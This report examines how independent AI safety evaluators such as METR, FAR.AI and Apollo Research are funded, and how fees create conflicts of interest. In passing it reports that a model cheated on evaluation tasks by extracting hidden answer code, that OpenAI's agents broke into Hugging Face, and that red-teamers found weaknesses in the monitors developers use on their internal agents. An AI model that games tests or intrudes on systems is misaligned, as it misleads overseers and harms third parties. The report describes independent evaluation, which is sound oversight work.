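# Paid evaluation and consulting work as income for independent AI safety organizations

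## What the paid work consists of and who buys it

Independent AI safety organizations study the dangers of advanced AI from outside the companies that build it. Most are small, and most are nonprofits. They advise clients and carry out third-party evaluations, which test or review a developer's model, methods or safety claims. Their clients are frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and government AI institutes, which test or study such models. Some organizations charge for this work and others do it for free. People in the field disagree about whether safety organizations should accept payment.

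The trade is young, and Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for licensed evaluators, estimates that it has a few dozen organizations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). No law requires a frontier developer to hire one, NPR reported, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it. In late September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Developers still decide for themselves whether to hire outside evaluators, which ones, and for how long.

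The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI developers, says developers want outside evaluators to confirm safety claims, use independent methods, and supplement the developers' own expertise.

### The services

The core service is testing what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main techniques. The cheapest is to give the model a large set of questions and have a second model grade the answers against a rubric written by experts. In an agent test, evaluators give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden string of text (a "flag") inside a computer system. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The Institute estimates that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks,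 including quality checks and reporting, and that tests involving full expert probing or uplift studies take several weeks, excluding quality checks and reporting.

Other tests assess a model's behaviour, checking whether it deceives its users, cheats on tasks or evades oversight. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of both kinds that the company arranged for GPT-5, released the same year, covering long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

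Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find out how they fail. Because people do most of it by hand, it covers less ground than automated testing. Red-teamers can also target a company's internal controls. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor agents inside their own companies.

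Sometimes an outsider reviews the developer's methods and runs no tests of its own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download and retrain, its staff retrained a copy to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the large developers have the computing equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks. It changed parts of the procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. In another review, METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, METR criticized the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had cited.

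OpenAI also uses the judgement of individual specialists, in what it calls subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, it invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, a term it reserves for stress tests of particular safeguards.

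Advice to governments makes up most of the rest. METR has a contract to provide technical assistance on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research charity, won a larger contract, one lot of an EU tender for technical assistance. Its members will monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the consortium, will spend three years supplying ready-made tests, writing new ones, and measuring how human experts do on the same tasks.

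Two further services appeared in the summer and autumn of 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face, and that METR took no payment for the work. Anthropic announced that it would take in embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who have continuing access inside the company, close to that of an employee.

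### One engagement from start to finish

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, show how a pre-release engagement runs. METR took no fee for its part, but the procedure is still a fair guide to paid work because OpenAI describes one set of confidentiality and review rules for its assessors, without distinguishing between those who accept payment and those who decline it.

The parties first agree on which risks and model versions to test, and for how many days. OpenAI says that it leaves the methods to the outside team. Evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do. When SecureBio tested a later OpenAI model, Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio cut down its plans to fit but received only four, NPR found. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that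 several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the developer's secrets, which affects how its staff work day to day. METR (2026) refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that project see the model's outputs. Its staff may comment on AI developers only on the basis of public information, and the policy asks them to avoid blanket statements about what a company can or cannot do.

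The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model), a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. METR also received written answers to a questionnaire about risk. SecureBio, which tested the same model for biological knowledge, had access to several checkpoints. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the one "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so readers have to take someone's word that the public would get the same model.

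Outside evaluators can depend on the developer for evidence as well as access when their own tests are inconclusive. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, with the higher figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. METR (2026) treated none of the numbers as robust. It judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

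The evaluator usually reports to the client privately before any findings become public. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, during the tests of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the public version omitted some context around that interim report, details of a checklist of assurances, and longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

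The developer often summarizes the outside evaluators' results in its own safety report, called a system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. The developer chooses what goes into the card, and NPR notes that details of how evaluators reached their results can be sparse.

Many evaluators therefore publish separately. METR posted its account of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It shows the developer a draft, and the developer may mark confidential business information for removal. The extent of a client's contractual control over publication is disputed, and OpenAI has published relevant excerpts from its agreements.

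### Buyers and sellers

METR names the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its risk assessments, but it charged none of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each said publicly that they pay for at least some outside evaluation.

Other companies also buy this work. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* lists firms that build "critical AI-powered applications" among the clients the charity will accept. The charity names none of them and warns that NDAs often prevent it from commenting on its engagements, so outsiders can see little of this part of the market.

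Among government AI institutes, the European AI Office is the clearest current buyer, as the METR contract and the consortium's tender show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with its own staff, partners with METR, and appears on METR's list of financial supporters. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also works directly with OpenAI.

The sellers take several legal forms. SecureBio, FAR.AI and METR are nonprofits, though METR sells only to government. A fiscally sponsored project is not a separate legal entity, so an established charity receives its money and answers for it to the tax authorities. FAR.AI was one for most of 2022, under the Players Philanthropy Fund, before it incorporated. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive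 behaviour, began as a fiscally sponsored project and is now a PBC. Ordinary companies also compete for this work, and Accenture is by far the largest of them. Another is Vals AI, a start-up that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, which grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

### Fees, grants and free model use

These organizations receive fees, grants or gifts, and free use of AI models. A fee pays for a defined service and counts as contract revenue. A grant or gift supports an organization or project, and the giver receives no service in return. Free model use cannot cover salaries, but it lowers the evaluator's expenses, because developers normally charge for each token (a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes, and long tests use many tokens.

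Organizations set their fees differently. FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where it can, because it believes a charity should not subsidize private companies, and gives discounts to public and nonprofit clients. Apollo Research also asks for fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio asks some companies to cover only the cost of running the assessment and declines funding in other engagements. It discloses in each public report whether it accepted funding.

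In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, that some decline it because of their "organizational philosophy", and that payment never depends on the results of an assessment. The compensation may be direct payment, subsidized model use, such as through API credits (prepaid access to the model), or both.

By that definition free tokens are compensation, but METR does not count them as such. It states that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it acknowledges "significant free tokens" from them. It has also disclosed that the free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Apollo, by contrast, takes fees from the organizations it evaluates but refuses miscellaneous grants or investments from them outside those contracts.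 An evaluator that says it takes "no money" from developers may therefore still receive other benefits from them.

### Conflict of interest and issuer-pays

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge fairly also stands to gain or lose by the judgement, whether or not this affects the judgement. A rule against payment by results removes only the most direct form of the conflict, because an evaluator may still hope for the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after giving an unfavourable report.

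Fees are one of several sources of conflicts of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also points to assessors who own shares in a developer or later take a job there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it encourages other companies to use Anthropic's products.

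In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being judged chooses and pays the judge. The term comes from credit rating, where a company that issues bonds selects and pays the agency that grades them. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture fits, since Anthropic picked the firm and funds its work directly. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits only in part, because OpenAI controlled who got access to the model but paid no fee.

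The dispute over paid work is about three factual questions: how much income it brings in, whether it makes an organization's budget more stable than donations alone would, and whether it changes what the organization chooses to study or is willing to say.

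## How much money is involved

In 2024, paid work brought in little money for the AI safety charities whose tax returns report it separately from gifts. METR, FAR.AI, Palisade Research and Redwood Research had a combined income of $41.2 million, and less than $0.8 million of it came from selling services of any kind. These four are not a representative sample, because several of the most active sellers are missing and the returns predate the contracts and embedded evaluations of 2026.

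### Income by organization

Most sizable US charities must file a Form 990, an annual tax return that separates contributions (gifts and grants) from program service revenue (income from services within the charity's mission). Program service revenue includes fees for testing models, but also conference tickets and membership fees for a shared office. The figure is therefore the most a charity could have earned from evaluation, and seldom the exact amount.

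The figures for METR come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, an entry in the news organization's database of charity returns. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* covers Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The returns for FAR.AI and Palisade are on Siviq, a website that reproduces returns field by field. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* gives the total from the 2024 return of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit.

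| Organization | Year | Total income | Program service revenue | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $13,639,155 | $0 | 0% |
| FAR.AI | 2023 | $8,076,314 | $339,412 | 4.2% |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $24,293,765 | $429,091 | 1.8% |
| Palisade Research | 2023 | $669,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Palisade Research | 2024 | $3,232,257 | $344,829 | 10.7% |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $13,904,248 | $0 | 0% |
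| Redwood Research | 2022 | $12,049,894 | $0 | 0% |
| Redwood Research | 2023 | $10,036,347 | $343,734 | 3.4% |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $22,060 | $0 | 0% |
| Center for AI Safety | 2024 | $10,235,085 | – | – |
| Apollo Research, Epoch AI, SecureBio, Transluce | 2024 | – | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure, which the organization may still have disclosed. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had to break down its income in the same return that gives the total.

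Palisade drew the largest share of its income from services. It described the $344,829 as "consulting / research", and its balance sheet lists the same amount as accounts receivable at the end of 2024, so it had apparently done the work but not yet been paid for any of it. Form 990 does not require a charity to name its clients, so the buyer could have been a developer, a government or another nonprofit.

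Redwood reported service income in only one of the four years, and ProPublica's summary doesn't describe the service. In 2024 its total income fell to $22,060 while it spent $2.9 million, drawing on earlier donations. A $10,000 contract would have made up almost a third of its income that year but covered only about 0.3% of its costs. Because donations are large and irregular, it is useful to compare service income with spending as well as with total income. In 2024, Palisade's service income equalled 23% of its costs, and FAR.AI's equalled 5%.

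METR sold no services in 2024. Contributions made up 99.7% of its income, and investments made up the rest. It has since taken on a contract with the European AI Office, which it says provides "a small part" of its income.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, publishes more about its donors than about its clients. Its *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $10 million for 2025 and $26.7 million for 2026 up to October. The page also lists 13 organizations that Epoch has worked with since 2024, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the European AI Office and an arm of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, but it gives no prices.

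Multiplying the number of projects Epoch lists by $30,000 would not give a reliable minimum for its income from them. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than that, but some of the listed projects may also have been smaller, and others may have involved no payment. Epoch also holds shares in semiconductor and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio, so contracts are not its only financial link to the industry.

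### FAR.AI's 2024 return

FAR.AI is the best organization to examine closely because it both sells evaluations and files a detailed return. Its 2024 revenue was $24,293,765, according to Siviq. Of this, $23,254,628 (95.7%) came from contributions, $610,046 from investment income, and the remaining $429,091 from program services.

FAR.AI labelled that money "earned revenue", which could cover several activities. It red-teamed frontier AI systems, worked with government AI security initiatives, held workshops, and ran a coworking space in Berkeley, California, with 40 to 50 members. If 45 members had each paid about $800 a month, a plausible price for a desk there, the coworking space alone would account for the whole sum.

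FAR.AI therefore earned at most 1.8% of its 2024 revenue from evaluation and consulting, and possibly nothing. That limit would include any fees from governments, since FAR.AI reported no government grants among its contributions.

The charity has promised to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, but it gave no figure with the promise. Its return lists service income as a single entry, not broken down by client. Even if all of that income came from for-profit developers, the fraction would be far below the 10% ceiling that FAR.AI has set for income from developers.

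FAR.AI's earned revenue grew by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, but its share of total revenue fell by more than half because contributions tripled. Spending also tripled, so earned revenue fell from 12% of costs to 5%. FAR.AI did not spend most of the new money that year, and the balance of funds that donors had restricted to particular purposes or periods rose from $1.4 million to $14.8 million.

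### Gifts compared with contracts

METR's fundraising best shows how large gifts can be. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's total income for 2024 was less than its share, so it must have received or recorded part of the money in other years.

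A year later, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR later secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Donors may spread the payments over several years, but the total is more than five times METR's income in 2024, almost nine times its spending that year, and about 90 times what the four charities with itemized returns earned from services in 2024.

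Money is no longer METR's main constraint. Before these commitments became public, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was short of researchers rather than funds. It had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR can therefore refuse fees easily. A contract of a few hundred thousand dollars would matter much more to a charity the size of Palisade, whose whole income in 2024 would have paid for six or seven people at METR's top salary.

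Developers do spend heavily on another kind of evaluation. LMArena, a for-profit company that uses public feedback to measure how well models perform, began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025. LMArena (2026) reports that by December its sales were running at more than $30 million a year, a rate extrapolated from a short period. If that is right, it was selling about $2.5 million of evaluation a month, roughly three times what the four charities earned from services in all of 2024. Its customers, which include OpenAI, Google and xAI, use the results to improve their products, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for safety testing. It does suggest that the charities' earnings are small for some reason other than developers being unable to pay.

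Contract revenue also understates how much work safety organizations do for clients, because donors sometimes cover the cost. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, describes a grant that funds FAR.AI to evaluate AI manipulation for a consortium of the European AI Office. A further $200,000 supports six months of manipulation testing for the same Office by Apart Research, another nonprofit. In both cases, philanthropists pay at least part of the cost of producing results that a government body will use.

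Donors are also subsidizing work inside developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. METR now has six employees working inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That is about a sixth of METR's staff, which recently numbered around 35. Since METR takes no money from developers, its donors and other funders pay for those six employees.

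Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. These figures cover AI safety in general, so they don't show how much Anthropic pays for the evaluation.

### Outside evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gauges the trade by counting evaluations instead of dollars. It maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. It then tests whether the funding is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

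The mapping covers 519 evaluations. Developers ran 68% of them internally, leaving about 166, or just over two per card. The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. The paper also finds that much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, a concentration significantly greater than expected by chance.

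*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a similar picture of the market, though it does not count evaluations. It describes a small number of specialized private evaluators and a few government agencies serving a handful of developers that take part voluntarily. With so few buyers and no legal duty to buy, low total contract revenue is unsurprising.

The ICML mapping's figure of 68% is a share of tests and could be far from the developers' share of spending. A round of automated tests and a human uplift study may each count as one evaluation, although their costs differ greatly. An outside evaluation may also involve no fee, as with METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

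The paper misses any private engagement that a developer chose to leave out of its system card. The paper also states that its network reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed payments would make evaluators look more independent of developers than they are, so the number of outside evaluators with developer funding is best read as a minimum.

### Why nobody can give a total

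Tax returns show this income only after a delay. METR's most recent return on ProPublica covers 2024, when it had no service income. Its work for the European AI Office will appear only in later filings, and income that any charity earns in late 2026 may not become public until well into 2027 or 2028.

The contracts are mostly confidential, and even organizations that name their clients, such as Epoch, may not publish prices. Specialist researchers also have little evidence to work with, and *Frontier AI Auditing* drew on its authors' experience of the field where published sources were unavailable.

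Fiscal sponsorship makes it harder to tell how much each organization earns, because a sponsored project's income appears in its sponsor's accounts. Any fees that FAR.AI earned as a sponsored project in 2022 belong in its sponsor's tax return. FAR.AI's totals for 2024 probably include money for at least one separate project, since its list of highly paid staff for that year includes the director of a "fiscally sponsored project".

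METR has a similar gap in its history. It began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that announced in September 2023 that the team would become independent. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equaled its surplus for that year, which implies that it began the year with no net assets on its own books. ProPublica lists no earlier METR return.

For-profit sellers disclose less than charities. They do not file a Form 990, and private American companies generally do not have to publish accounts. Small companies in the United Kingdom must file a balance sheet but can leave out the profit and loss account, which would show their sales. Apollo Research did not have to file its own public Form 990 when it was a sponsored project, and does not have to file one now that it is a public benefit corporation.

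The division between gifts and contracts is also less clear than it looks on a tax return, because public money can be recorded as either. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its donors but describes its income from the European AI Office as a contract. Free use of models is even harder to count. METR does not put a dollar value on its free tokens, and two organizations with the same reported income could be receiving very different amounts of help.

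These gaps leave the public record least complete for evaluators that accept payment from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, as examples of specialized private evaluators. Of the four, only METR has a figure for service income in the table, and it does not charge developers.

If Palisade's label is accurate, the four charities with itemized returns earned between $344,829 and $773,920 from evaluation and consulting work in 2024, or 0.8% to 1.9% of their combined income. The total is at the low end if none of FAR.AI's earned revenue came from such work, and at the high end if all of it did.

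No defensible range exists for the whole field in 2024 or later years, and the small total for 2024 could quickly become outdated. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At an assumed cost of $200,000 to $500,000 per person per year, those two person-years of work would cost $0.4 million to $1 million for staff alone. If OpenAI pays Apollo on that scale, this engagement could bring in more than the four charities together earned from services in 2024.

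## The case for refusing developers' money

METR takes no payment for assessing developers' models. The main argument for this policy is that outsiders cannot tell whether a fee influenced an evaluator's judgement, so an evaluator that wants readers to trust it should not take one. METR also says that donations leave it free to choose its own research. Critics can reply that METR gives rich companies free labour, and that it still accepts free use of their models, which is valuable.

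### METR's rules

METR's ban on compensation covers all its risk assessments. The assessments it lists are capability evaluations of new models, reviews of developers' own risk reports, the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the *Frontier Risk Report*. In that report, a pilot published in May 2026, METR assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

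METR's statement that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" describes its record, whereas the ban on compensation is a standing policy.

According to METR's *Why donate?*, the organization also cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" would stop an employee from asking a foundation to give in their place. Employees often own shares in the company they work for, so their wealth can depend on its success. The published sentence doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may have the same interest.

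METR used to be less strict. In an earlier appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said it was open to gifts from developers' employees, with constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of its funding.

METR promises to mitigate any remaining conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the unmitigated ones in its assessment reports. It leaves the methods out of its public summary and covers them in a longer policy. The usual way to mitigate a conflict is recusal, which means keeping anyone with a stake in the result off the assessment. For example, if a researcher's partner works at Anthropic, a colleague can review Anthropic's report instead.

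Recusal cannot remove a conflict that the whole organization shares. Everyone at METR benefits from good relations with developers, so no unaffected colleague could take over. METR can only disclose the conflict and leave readers to decide how much to discount its findings. It must also keep developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that apply to its funding and its relationships with developers as well as to unreleased models.

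### Why an honest evaluator might still refuse a fee

Much of an evaluator's work is judgement that readers cannot check. For example, Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. But METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

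METR had also read material that Anthropic did not publish, so no outsider could fully retrace its reasoning. If Anthropic had paid for the review, a sceptic could have suspected METR of agreeing with the conclusion to please a client, and METR could not have proved otherwise. Its staff might not even have known whether the payment had swayed them, since people can be biased without noticing.

This suspicion makes an evaluator's approval weaker evidence of safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that an honest evaluator is right 90% of the time about both safe and unsafe models. A reader who trusts the evaluator should be 90% confident that a model it clears is safe. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a fee has led the evaluator to clear every model regardless of the evidence, that confidence should fall to about 77%, even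 if the evaluator was honest.

In this example, the fee makes only favourable findings less credible. A biased evaluator would never issue an unfavourable one, so readers can still be 90% confident that a model the evaluator fails is unsafe. Developers most want the public to believe the favourable findings, so a developer with a safe model has its own reason to prefer an evaluator it does not pay.

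Disclosing the fee gives readers a reason to be suspicious but does not help them judge how suspicious to be. Refusing the fee removes that reason.

The benefit of refusing fees depends on how often fees sway evaluators. If a reader thinks the chance is 1% instead of 20%, taking fees lowers their confidence in a cleared model only from 90% to 89%, which would hardly justify giving up the income. The argument also applies to every other interest that might influence an evaluator, including those of its donors.

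### Freedom to choose research

METR's second argument is that independent funding has been "crucial for our ability to pursue the most promising research directions". Gifts made through Every.org, the donation platform it recommends, are unrestricted, so METR decides how to spend them.

Some of METR's research would have been hard to sell to a developer. In a randomized trial, it found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission the study. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so there was no client to pay for the work.

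METR also publishes the questions it wants developers to help it answer. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether training hides evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. A paid evaluator could propose the same questions, but might find it harder to insist on them if a client wanted a narrower evaluation.

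These examples make METR's claim plausible but don't prove it. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Epoch AI accepts contracts from AI companies but gets most of its funding from grants and donations. An organization can therefore have paying clients without depending on them for all its research. Developers also influence how METR spends its time, even though they don't pay it. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models. Its staff have to be available when a developer offers access to an unreleased model, whatever else they had planned to study.

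### The costs METR admits

METR needs researchers who understand how developers train their models and build safeguards, and developers want to hire the same people. In its forum appeal, METR said it therefore had "to compete with labs directly for talent". It called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on doing more and better research, and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies were raising pay so quickly. On its *Careers* page, METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

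The developers whose money METR refuses largely determine what it has to pay its staff. Whenever they raise salaries, METR must ask donors for more, even if it does no additional work.

METR's $71 million in new commitments has eased this problem for now, but a newer evaluator that refused fees might have to lay off staff or close. The public would then have one fewer outside evaluator, which could be worse than having one with a disclosed conflict of interest. The case for refusal is much stronger for an organization that can replace the money.

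### Whether free work subsidizes rich companies

When METR works for free, donors fund work that a developer could easily afford. FAR.AI charges developers market rates partly to avoid this. Apollo Research also argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, and wants the field to model itself on larger, well-established industries.

Developers benefit from the free work. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's review of the Anthropic report included advice on improving the company's staff surveys. Companies routinely pay consultants for both kinds of help.

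The best reply is that donors are paying for public information. METR publishes reports on these engagements, and the public gains more from reports it can trust. Developers also save little compared with what they spend. Even if the six METR employees inside Anthropic cost $500,000 each per year, the $3 million total would be at most 1.5% of Anthropic's planned investment in AI safety.

A fee would also do little to relieve METR's shortage of researchers, because its staff would still spend the same amount of time on work for developers.

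This reply works well for published risk assessments, but less well for work that mainly helps a developer fix its own systems, because the public report is then a by-product. METR could reduce the subsidy by doing less of that work, or by accepting it only when the findings would be useful to other companies and to governments.

Free work could also undercut evaluators that need to charge. A developer that can get a respected assessment from METR for nothing has less reason to buy one. Still, OpenAI has signed with Apollo, which normally charges, as well as with METR. The largest developers do not seem to choose evaluators mainly on price, although smaller ones might.

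### Free model use and access

METR accepts free tokens from developers, though it refuses their money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied tokens and access, which METR uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". In its forum appeal, METR said several developers provided ongoing free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models.

Free use of a model during a test of that model is easy to defend, because the developer is supplying the thing being tested. Free use for METR's other research and engineering is closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it. A critic can fairly say that METR still accepts something of monetary value from developers, even though it refuses their cash.

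Supporters of METR's policy can answer that free tokens are less dangerous than fees. An evaluator cannot pay salaries with tokens, so nobody's job depends directly on a developer's goodwill. If a company withdrew free use of its released models, METR could buy the tokens with donors' money. By contrast, losing a major client could force an evaluator that relies on fees to lay off staff.

This answer does not apply to access to unreleased models, which METR cannot buy elsewhere. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse to let it test the next model, even if METR accepted no fees.

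METR's history shows how little independence an unpaid evaluator can have. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in 2023 under NDAs, with no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. OpenAI did not let it retrain GPT-4 or test the final version. METR later described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, and said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. Its access has improved greatly since then, and it now publishes detailed reports, still without taking a fee.

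METR's position on developers' money would be easier to defend if it paid the normal price for the released models it uses in its own research and engineering. It could then limit free use to testing the supplier's models and publish an estimate of what that use was worth. It can probably afford to do this. METR would still depend on developers for access until they were required to admit outside evaluators.

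### Where another organization draws the line

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, has a similar policy. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, announced the institute in January 2026 and argued that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes its aim as making outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

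AVERI has since audited Google DeepMind. Brundage said it "didn't take any compensation for this work", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. METR's rule also excludes gifts from junior employees, so an engineer at a developer could apparently donate to AVERI but not to METR.

METR and AVERI both accept free model use. AVERI takes API credits, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), so it is open to the same criticism as METR. SecureBio, by contrast, refuses payment only for some engagements.

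AVERI has also pointed to a possible remedy for dependence on access, noting that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. MINT Research cites an article on AVERI's site in which Carly Tryens urges policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep and secure access. If such duties were enforceable, evaluators could publish harsh findings with less fear of losing access to the next model, whether or not they charged developers.

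Neither organization's policy requires every evaluator to refuse fees. METR has said that its top priority is to develop the science of evaluation, that it designs tests for others to use, and that it would welcome others to the field. Brundage expects regulation and pressure from insurers and AI companies to create demand for audits. Donors can pay for a few pilot assessments, but they may be unwilling to fund audits of every frontier model indefinitely, especially when the companies that profit from those models can afford to pay.

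## The case for charging developers within limits

Some charities charge developers but limit how much they take and what a client can demand in return. They reason that developers can afford to pay, and that a charity can accept modest fees without depending on them. FAR.AI has published a detailed set of limits. These are fairly new, since a version of its disclosure page, *Financials and Transparency*, from before mid-2024 has no consulting policy.

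A limit on income from developers is hard to set. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside developers, recommends that these evaluators avoid "significant commercial ties" to the companies they assess, but people could disagree widely about what counts as significant. FAR.AI has set its limit at 10% of its revenue.

### Reasons to charge

Charging developers spares donors from subsidizing them and can fund other research. FAR.AI, for example, promises to put its consulting income towards its charitable mission. If a test costs $35,000 to run and sells for $50,000, the remaining $15,000 can fund work that no company would commission.

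Consulting also gives researchers access to systems that outsiders cannot see, such as unreleased models and their safeguards. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, the charity describes pre-deployment testing and consulting as ways to get developers to adopt its research. A researcher who has invented a defence can learn from a client whether it works on a real product and why the client's engineers might reject it.

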